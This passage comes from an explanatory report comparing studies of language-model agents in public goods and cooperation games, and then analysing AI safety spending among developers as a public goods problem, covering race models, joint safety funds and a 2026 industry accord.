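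The models that cooperated relied more on rewards than people did. People punished 1.66 times for every reward, while GPT-4o never punished and Llama punished about once for every 17 rewards. Rewarding leaves the group with more tokens, because a reward only moves a token from one player to another, whereas a punishment removes 4 tokens from the group, 1 from the punisher and 3 from the target. But it takes more tokens to deter free riding with rewards than with punishment. In a full group of seven, an agent gains about 15 tokens by keeping all 20 of its own. The other players could cancel that gain by spending slightly more than five tokens on punishment, but with rewards they would have to give each contributor about 15 tokens that the free rider did not receive. The agents' generosity to each other might therefore not last against a player determined to exploit it.

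### Newer models and what the instructions ask for

Two 2026 studies of newer models seem to conflict with this work and with each other. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in four social dilemmas, including a public goods game with three players and an MPCR of 0.5. When each game was played once with nothing added, the newer models nearly always defected, whether or not they used reasoning. Only the oldest model, GPT-4o, often cooperated, though it still kept its points about 80 percent of the time in the public goods game.

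In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) found that cooperation rates across 25 models ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. Reasoning made little difference. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation rate was 40 percent without reasoning and 39 percent with it, and DeepSeek-R1 cooperated slightly more than DeepSeek-V3.

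The experiments differed in what they told the models and in what they had them play:

| Study | Goal given to the model | Game behind the main result | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Shirado | None | Public goods, four players | 1 |
| Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues | None | Public goods with optional sanctions, seven players | 15 |
| Tewolde and colleagues | Maximize your own points | Average of four dilemmas, one of them public goods | 1 |
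| Affonso | None in the sample prompt | Average of ten games, three of them public goods | Mostly 10 |

These differences probably explain most of the disagreement, because some of the same models cooperated in one study and mostly defected in another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash defected in Tewolde and colleagues' single-round games but cooperated at rates of 69 and 57 percent in Affonso's repeated ones. In single-round public goods games with the same MPCR, GPT-4o contributed 96 percent of the time in Li and Shirado's study and about 20 percent of the time in Tewolde and colleagues'. Tewolde and colleagues told it to maximize its own points and had it reason first, and either change could have lowered its contributions. Gemini 3 Flash defected even without reasoning, which suggests that the stated goal has a considerable effect by itself.

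If a model is told to maximize its own points in a single round and it keeps them, it has given the correct answer. This shows that the model understood the game and followed the instruction, but it is little evidence of what the model would do if a user asked for something else.

Cooperating can be profitable when a game is repeated. Some of the opponents in Affonso's games were simple programs, such as tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. Against that program, even a selfish player gains by cooperating until near the end. Gemini 3 Pro behaved this way, cooperating 54 percent of the time in the ninth round and never in the tenth, which was known to be the last. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 percent of the time in the last round, when cooperating could no longer increase its payoff.

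The cooperation rates, which range from 1.5 to 71.5 percent, also don't cleanly rank the models, because the models faced different opponents. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 93 percent of the time after its opponent cooperated and 4.5 percent after its opponent defected, so its overall rate depends heavily on whom it played. It and the other frontier models played only fixed programs, once each per game, while GPT-5 Nano and the other cheaper models also played each other. The average can't be read as a contribution rate either, because four of the ten games are versions of the two-player prisoner's dilemma and the description of the public goods games is ambiguous. It says that contributions are multiplied by the MPCR and then shared equally. If that is literally true, each token contributed at an MPCR of 0.8 would return only 0.8 tokens to the whole group, so contributing would leave the group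 worse off.

### Contracts and mediators

If agents will often be told to pursue their users' interests, changing the game may work better than hoping for generous models. Tewolde and colleagues compared several such changes, scoring the average payoff from 0 percent, when everyone defects, to 100 percent, when everyone cooperates. Without any changes, the models scored 7 percent across the four games.

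Contracts worked best, at 80 percent. Each agent proposed payments that depended on what the players did. The agents voted on the proposals, and each then decided whether to accept the winning one. In the three-player game, a player with 1 point gains half a point by keeping it. A contract that makes anyone who keeps their point pay 0.6 to the others turns that gain into a loss, and if everyone contributes, nobody pays. In the public goods game, 94 percent of the proposed contracts made contributing at least as good for a player as keeping the point, whatever the others did.

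Mediation reached 70 percent. An agent could delegate its decision to a mediator that followed a published plan. For example, the mediator might contribute for everyone if all three players delegated, and otherwise contribute nothing for those who did. Delegating under this plan is safe because nobody can free ride on the players who delegate. The weaker models sometimes failed to delegate even when it was clearly the best choice.

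The score was 59 percent when agents repeated the game with the same partners. It was 32 percent when partners changed every round and agents could see each other's records, and 23 percent when they could also see the records of earlier partners. In the donor game, by contrast, Vallinder and Hughes found that Claude agents cooperated more when they had this extra information.

Tewolde and colleagues also simulated users switching to whichever models earned the most. Without any mechanism, the score fell to 2 percent. With contracts, mediation or repetition, it rose to 99 percent or more, because defecting was no longer an advantage and the models that handled the mechanism badly lost their users. The experimenters' software enforced the commitments that contracts and mediation depend on, and agents outside the laboratory would need someone to enforce them.

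### Selfish strategies in large groups

Competition among users had a much worse effect in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had three models write complete strategies as computer programs instead of choosing a move in every round. Some prompts asked for a strategy that served the group and others for a selfish one. Averaged over every possible course of a short public goods game, Claude Haiku 4.5's group-minded programs contributed 68 percent of the time and its selfish ones 8 percent.

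The researchers then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and attitude of users who earned more. In public goods games with groups of four, 40 percent of users still chose group-minded strategies at the end, and total earnings reached 65 percent of the possible range. In groups of 64, only 11 percent did, and earnings reached 4 percent of the range.

Willis and colleagues kept the multiplier at 2 for both group sizes, so the MPCR was 0.5 with four players and only 0.03 with 64. That drop alone may explain the lower cooperation in the larger groups, as it did in Isaac and Walker's experiments with people. The result therefore does not establish that large groups of agents cannot sustain cooperation. Testing group size by itself would have required a multiplier of 32 in the groups of 64.

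A second game in the study suggests that group size matters in other ways. Every player in this game receives a fixed benefit if at least half the group contributes, so the benefit does not shrink as the group grows. Earnings still fell, from 57 percent of the possible range in groups of four to 23 percent in groups of 64. One likely reason is that a single contribution rarely decides the outcome in a large group. Willis and colleagues also point out that small groups are more likely to consist entirely of cooperators, who then do well enough for others to copy them.

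### From games to real behaviour

Some researchers who use these games want models to stand in for human subjects, which would be cheaper than recruiting people. Others want to predict how agents will behave once companies deploy them. A model could be useful for only one of these purposes.

Models used as substitutes for people can match the average human contribution without matching the behaviour behind it. Llama's average contribution was close to the human figure, but it used rewards instead of punishment. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) compared Qwen 2.5 models of six sizes with human data from the standard four-player game. At every size, the models' contributions stayed flat or rose over the ten rounds, whereas human contributions usually decline. The models also did not cut their contributions when the instructions identified a round as the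 last. Not every model behaves this way in the last round, as Gemini 3 Pro's sudden defection shows.

Predicting how deployed agents will behave is harder, because small changes to a game can greatly affect the result. When Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues retold the game as a story, Llama still cooperated and o1-mini still defected. But stating a goal can change the result completely, and deployed agents are usually given one. Models have also probably been trained on a great deal of text about famous games, and Vallinder and Hughes warn that some games may appear more often in one model's training data than in another's. A model that recognizes a public goods game may repeat what it learned in training about the right way to play, but it may not recognize the same dilemma in an everyday task, such as deciding how heavily to use an online service that many other agents share.

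Even in people, these games are poor predictors of behaviour outside them. *On the External Validity of Social Preference Games* (Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez, 2019) compared participants' play in several such games with their behaviour in the field and their own reports of past behaviour. The games explained little of either. Models might be more consistent than people, but none of the experiments described here compared an agent's play with its conduct in a real task.

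The results also go out of date quickly. Affonso found that cooperation among OpenAI's small models fell from 50 percent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano, while among Google's Flash models it rose from 8 to 57 percent. All the models in these studies came out before the summer of 2026, so the results may not describe the agents companies are deploying now.

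## AI safety work as a public good among developers

The companies that build AI models may be playing a public goods game. If one pays for AI safety research and publishes the results, its rivals can use them for free. The evidence on whether this happens consists of arguments, mathematical models and a few published figures on what the companies have funded together.

### Which safety work is a public good

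One person's use of a public good leaves just as much for everyone else, and nobody can shut others out of it. The Oxford-led report *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) applies this definition to AI. Published research fits the definition well. A method for seeing how a model arrives at its outputs works as well for the tenth developer as for the first, and its inventor can't take it back after publication. Shared safety tests fit for the same reasons.

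Other safety work fits the definition of a public good less well. Many companies could use a safety technique at once, but a developer can exclude them by keeping it secret. Computing power and specialist researchers are private goods, since a researcher who works for one company is not available to another. A company that makes its product more reliable gets much of the benefit itself, through sales. But preventing a catastrophe benefits everyone, including developers that took no precautions.

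Some safety work also makes AI systems more capable. Blomquist and colleagues consider monitoring tools, testing protocols and shutdown mechanisms fairly easy to separate from capabilities, but not alignment or reliability research. Where safety and capabilities overlap, a developer has a private reason to do the work but also a reason to keep the results from its rivals.

### An example with five developers

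In a hypothetical example, five developers have $10 million each, and every $1 million spent on shared safety research is worth $0.4 million to each of them, so the marginal per capita return (MPCR) is 0.4. A developer that spends $1 million creates $2 million of benefits for the group but gets back only $0.4 million. If all five spend everything, each ends up with benefits worth $20 million. But a developer that keeps all its money while the other four spend all of theirs ends up with $26 million. If the developers care only about their own earnings and can't make binding agreements, none of them contributes.

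Now suppose that one large developer values each $1 million of research at $1.2 million, perhaps because it has more business to lose if an accident turns the public against AI. It gains $0.2 million on every million it spends, whatever the others do, so it spends all $10 million. It ends up with $12 million, and the four free riders with $14 million each. The group still gets only a fifth of the research it could afford. The economist Mancur Olson called a group "privileged" if some member gains enough from the good to provide it alone. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that powerful states might act this way on AI safety.

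The linear game leaves out private returns and rivalry, and either could change this outcome. A developer's own research may bring it benefits that others don't share, such as a better reputation or a head start in using the results. A smaller developer would pay if these benefits exceeded $0.6 million for each million it spent. Rivalry discourages spending. Each million that the large developer spends is worth $1.6 million to its four competitors combined. If it loses more than 12.5 cents of business for every dollar they gain, its $0.2 million profit on that million disappears and it stops paying.

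Blomquist and colleagues don't estimate the MPCR of safety research, and there appears to be no published estimate elsewhere, so the claim that developers face this dilemma at all is an assumption. If the MPCR among the five were 0.15, each $1 million spent on the research would return only $0.75 million to them in total, and they would have no reason to pay even under a binding contract. The research could still be well worth funding, because most of the people an AI accident could harm are not developers. In that case, the money would have to come from outside the industry, or a government would have to require the companies to pay.

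### Total effort, best effort and weakest effort

The linear game adds contributions together. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that some public goods depend instead on the best single effort or the weakest. His example of the weakest-effort case was an island where each resident maintains part of the sea wall, so the lowest part determines whether the island floods. Blomquist and colleagues find all three cases in AI safety.

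| What the benefit depends on | Example in AI safety | What self-interested developers would do |
|---|---|---|
| Total effort | Developing shared tests and standards | Contribute too little |
| Best effort | A research breakthrough | Leave it to one developer, or wait for each other |
| Weakest effort | Careful deployment, if one accident harms everyone | Take as much care as they expect from the least careful rival |

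Suppose a breakthrough costs $5 million and is worth $2 million to each of the five developers. The group would gain $10 million in value, but no developer would buy it alone. A joint fund could solve the problem by collecting $1 million from each and returning the money unless all five paid. If the breakthrough were worth $6 million to each, any of them would pay for it alone if necessary, but each would prefer that a rival did. The likely problems would then be delay and duplicated work.

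Careful deployment is different because its benefits depend on the least careful developer. Suppose every developer gains $2 million for each $1 million that the least careful one spends on precautions. If four developers spend $1 million each and the fifth spends nothing, the fifth saves $1 million but loses $2 million in benefits, so free riding leaves it $1 million worse off. If even one of the other four spends nothing, however, the fifth developer's precautions are wasted. Each developer therefore needs to know that the others are being careful, which audits could show. In the linear game that knowledge would not help, because contributing loses money whatever the others do.

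Actual accident risks probably fall between these cases. If five developers each have an independent 99 percent chance of avoiding a disaster, the chance that all of them avoid one is about 95 percent. If one developer's chance drops to 80 percent, the overall chance drops to about 77 percent, and it would rise only to 80 percent even if the other four became perfectly safe. A minimum standard for every developer therefore matters more in deployment than in research, where one generous developer can do a lot of good.

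### When private incentives fall short

Unsafe products usually cost their makers money, so one might expect AI companies to invest in safety without any cooperation. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, all three then at OpenAI, explain why the usual incentives may be weaker for AI:

- Customers can't easily judge how safe a complex model is, and even its developer may not be able to measure the risk.
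- Courts can make a company pay for harm, but not more than it owns, so it has too little reason to guard against the largest disasters. Diffuse harms, such as declining trust in online information, are hard to blame on any one company.
- Regulators need detailed technical knowledge and may act too slowly, and companies can move to countries with looser rules.

Competition can further weaken companies' incentives to invest in safety. When one company cuts its safety spending to move faster, its rivals become less likely to finish first and have a reason to cut theirs too. All of them can end up in roughly the same positions as before, but with riskier systems. This argument assumes that being first brings at least a moderate advantage. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that it may not, since companies that enter later can build on the leader's research. They also assume that companies care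 only about profit, which they regard as a worst case rather than a realistic description.

"The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development" identifies five conditions that make two companies more likely to both develop AI responsibly. Each company is more likely to cooperate if it trusts the other to do the same, gains more when both cooperate, and loses more when neither does. It is also more likely to cooperate if it would lose less by cooperating alone and gain less by exploiting the other's cooperation.

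A hypothetical example shows how these factors interact. Suppose a company earns 10 if both cooperate and 4 if neither does. If only one cooperates, it earns 2 and the other earns 9. A company should then cooperate if it thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to do so. A fine of 1 for cutting corners would lower that threshold to one-third. But if a company could earn 12 instead of 9 by exploiting a cooperative rival, then without a fine it would expect to earn less by cooperating in a single encounter, however much it trusted the other. Building trust is therefore a good remedy in some races, but in others it doesn't help by itself unless the companies deal with each other repeatedly and can retaliate.

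Askell and colleagues recommend correcting false beliefs about the AI race, collaborating on research, opening AI development to more oversight and rewarding high safety standards. They also compare two older attempts at self-regulation. The US nuclear industry's inspection body has a better reputation than the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, possibly because a government regulator monitors the nuclear scheme and can impose meaningful sanctions. This explanation would fit the laboratory evidence that contributions stay higher when free riders can expect punishment.

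Blomquist and colleagues are more cautious about treating safety as a shared responsibility. They worry that doing so could make the few leading developers and states less accountable for risks that mostly come from them. Companies might also invest less in safety research if others expected them to give away the results. They recommend no specific policy, but suggest matching the solution to the problem. For example, an international agreement is wasted effort if individual companies can do the work themselves.

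### Models of the race

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) adds a prize for finishing first, which the linear game lacks. In its model, each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. A developer's chance of winning equals its share of the total performance. The winner receives the prize unless there is a disaster, in which case nobody receives it and everyone suffers a loss. Each developer therefore pays for its own safety, but all of them benefit from it.

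The odds that a developer avoids causing a disaster are

$$s = A\,X_s^{\alpha}\,p^{-\theta}, \qquad p = B\,X_p^{\beta}$$

Here $X_s$ and $X_p$ are the computing power used for safety and for performance, $p$ is performance, and $A$ and $B$ measure how productive that computing power is. The exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ describe how quickly safety and performance improve with more computing power. The most important number is $\theta$, which measures how much harder a system becomes to keep safe as its performance improves.

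Jensen and colleagues used the model to ask whether making computing power more expensive would reduce the risk. With identical developers, a higher price reduces the risk only if $\theta$ is greater than $\alpha/\beta$. For example, if $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 0.5 and a developer doubles both kinds of spending, its odds of avoiding disaster fall by 29 percent when $\theta$ is 2 but rise by 19 percent when $\theta$ is 0.5. Cheaper computing power therefore increases the risk in the first case and reduces it in the second. The policy advice depends on the value of $\theta$, which is an assumption of the model and not a measurement.

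Charging developers different prices can also help. A large enough subsidy to one developer makes a disaster arbitrarily unlikely if that developer does not value performance for its own sake, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can concentrate on safety. Smaller subsidies can backfire, even when they go to a developer that is somewhat more cautious than the others. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* judges policies only by the probability of disaster, so it does not count the harm that a single dominant developer might do.

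*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. Firms divide limited resources between speed, which makes them more likely to be first, and safety, which reduces the risk of catastrophe but slows them down. When a fixed amount of resources is split among more firms, they devote more of it to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

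When more than a critical number of firms are competing, they keep racing to build AGI even though they expect it to do them more harm than good. A firm that quits would still suffer from a catastrophe caused by another firm, so it may as well stay in and try to win. Giving each firm more resources always speeds up AGI, but makes it safer only when the number of firms is below that critical number.

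*Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, from the University of Chicago, reports that a firm in this race can lead even selfish rivals to slow down by credibly committing to more safety and less speed, which would not happen in the linear game. A cautious government-sponsored project could have the same effect. Under this model, self-interest could also explain why some AI companies call for regulation, because a rule that binds everyone lets each of them be more careful without falling behind.

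Competition can make companies release AI systems too late as well as too early. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that first-mover advantages can lead firms to release too early, especially when their technologies are similar. But firms may also wait to learn from a rival's experience. In that case, the public good is information about what goes wrong, and the first firm to deploy bears the burden of producing it.

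### What developers have paid for together

Developers contribute to some shared research, contrary to the simplest prediction of the linear game. The AI Safety Fund dates from late 2023 and has a little over $10 million, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* (2025). The money came from the Forum's four founding members (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) and from philanthropists. The Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page names the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn among the donors. Even if the four companies had provided all the money, they would have paid an average of only about $2.5 million each.

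The UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in 2025. The project's first round awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects. Its funders include Canadian and Australian government bodies as well as OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. UKTN's *OpenAI and Microsoft pledge millions to fund UK's AI Security Institute* (2026) reports that Anthropic backed it from the start. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* reports that OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, which is about a fifth of the first-round total. When OpenAI announced the grant, worth $7.5 million, it said that no single organization could ensure that AGI is safe and beneficial.

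These are small sums for companies that spend billions of dollars on developing AI, since $7.5 million is less than 1 percent of $1 billion. That is consistent with free riding but doesn't prove it, because developers also publish safety research by their own staff, which rivals can use as freely as jointly funded work. A fair test would have to count that research and roughly estimate how much the companies would spend if they could agree on a common level.

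The voluntary accord that six companies signed at the White House on September 29, 2026 mainly concerns each company's internal practices. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia agreed to four layers of oversight: internal controls on their models, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. None of these terms requires a company to contribute money, staff or research to a shared effort.

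Such commitments are better suited to the weakest-effort problem, where companies need assurance that their rivals are also being careful. Outside audits could provide that assurance if rivals learned the results. But the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and President Trump called it morally binding. In the experiments with language-model agents, by contrast, software enforced the contracts. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, which is the closest the accord comes to a shared contribution. Other developers could use these standards and practices if the companies published them.
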